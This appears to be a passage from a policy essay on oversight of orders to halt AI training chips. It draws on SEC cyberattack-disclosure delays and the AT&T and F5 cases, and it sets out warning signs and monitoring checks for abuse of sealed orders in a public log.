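Since December 2023, US securities law has required a public company that suffers a cyberattack to disclose it within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, meaning important to investors. The Attorney General can delay this, with limited extensions, by telling the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

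The delay lasts up to 30 days. The Attorney General can extend it by up to 30 days on the same grounds, then by a final 60 in extraordinary circumstances, and only for national security. Any delay beyond these 120 days needs an order from the SEC. The test in Justice Department guidelines is whether publishing the news would cause the harm, which is stricter than whether the attack was dangerous. A chip panel should apply the same test, since almost any order to stop a chip will involve some danger.

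The phone company AT&T appears to have been the first to disclose such a delay. It learned on April 19, 2024 that a hacker claimed to have its customers' call records. The Justice Department approved a delay on May 9 and another on June 5, and AT&T told the public on July 12, 84 days after learning of the claim. F5, which makes networking equipment, discovered an intrusion on August 9, 2025, obtained a delay on September 12, and disclosed the attack on October 15. Both delays were well short of the 120-day limit.

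Two cases are too few to show whether the limits would hold under pressure. There also seems to be no official count of how many companies asked for a delay or how many requests the department turned down, and the public learned of these delays only after they ended. A chip log would improve on this by showing every seal and extension on the day it began.

However, these periods would be much too long for chips. By day 30, when the Attorney General's first delay would end, the favored operator would have nearly finished its training run, and the second delay would outlast the run. The Attorney General is also part of the government that would benefit from a seizure, so a judge or the panel should grant the extensions.

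### Signs that somebody is abusing the seals

| Failure | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|
| Custodian never opens an entry | Entries past their opening date |
| Officials renew a seal endlessly | Opening dates that keep moving, and a rising average age of seals |
| Somebody destroys the order | Custodian cannot prove that it still has the order |
| Agency fills the log with meaningless entries | Opened orders that are blank or repeat the same reason |
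| Agency controls the custodian | No refusals, no early openings, and targets who seem to know what is coming |

The share of entries still sealed past their opening date is the easiest warning sign to calculate, but it can mislead. If the log gained 5,000 entries a week, or 260,000 a year, and the custodian left 50 of them sealed, the share would be about 0.02%. That looks like a clerical error, yet slowing 50 chips can be enough to hold back a training run. Monitors should also track the number of overdue entries, which should normally be zero. Chips that read a current copy of the log could also stop obeying any sealed order that was overdue for opening, so officials would gain nothing by delaying.

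Officials who cannot renew a seal may issue a new order against the same chip, much as the Indian government issued short shutdown orders one after another in Delhi. Outsiders would see nothing unusual until the custodian opened the entries. The panel should therefore count the total time each chip has spent under seal.

A destroyed order looks the same as one that the custodian is late in opening. Requiring the custodian to prove every month that it still knows the contents, using the simplest of Frankle and colleagues' proofs, would distinguish the two. Each proof would have to include the latest tree head, or the custodian could prepare a year of proofs in advance and then destroy the file. A missing proof would warn of a problem months before the opening date.

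Blank entries are part of the design, so monitors should look for a change in their number. If the agency has used 200 real entries a week for two years and suddenly uses 4,900, monitors should ask why. Repetitive reasons are harder to interpret because smuggling cases resemble one another.

A captured custodian is the hardest failure to detect. Kleppmann worries that the board overseeing interceptions might become too docile, and relies on the public count to provoke a debate. If a panel approves every request, it may be captured, or the agency may be bringing only strong cases. A second reviewer, from another country, would help by privately opening a random tenth of each week's entries. If the agency misused 50 entries, the chance of the reviewer seeing at least one would be 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. If it misused only one, the chance would be 10%. The selection would need to use numbers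 that the agency could not predict, such as drand's. Governments would dislike showing live cases to a foreigner, but might accept a retired judge whom the agency had no part in choosing.

### Why a year is too late

If the law let officials seal any order for a year, the favored operator would finish its run of 10²⁶ operations on day 35. Even if the custodian opened every entry on time, no one would read the orders for another 330 days. By then, the group might also have replaced the custodian and the judges.

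Opening a record late still deters officials somewhat, because they can expect prosecutors to read the order if their side loses. In the earlier formula, late opening raises c, the chance of punishment after a failed attempt, but not s, the chance that somebody exposes the attempt in time. A group that puts its chances of success at 90% would therefore not lower that estimate.

Sealed entries would help historians and courts more. The public first heard of the alleged order behind Ukraine's 2022 Starlink outage 34 months later, from insiders whom SpaceX contradicted. An entry unsealed after a year would have shown 22 months sooner whether there was an order, who gave it and when. A court could use such entries to work out how much computing power each rival had lost.

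The one-year seal may therefore suit papers explaining an action that everyone already knows about, but chips should refuse any sealed command with an opening date more than seven days away.
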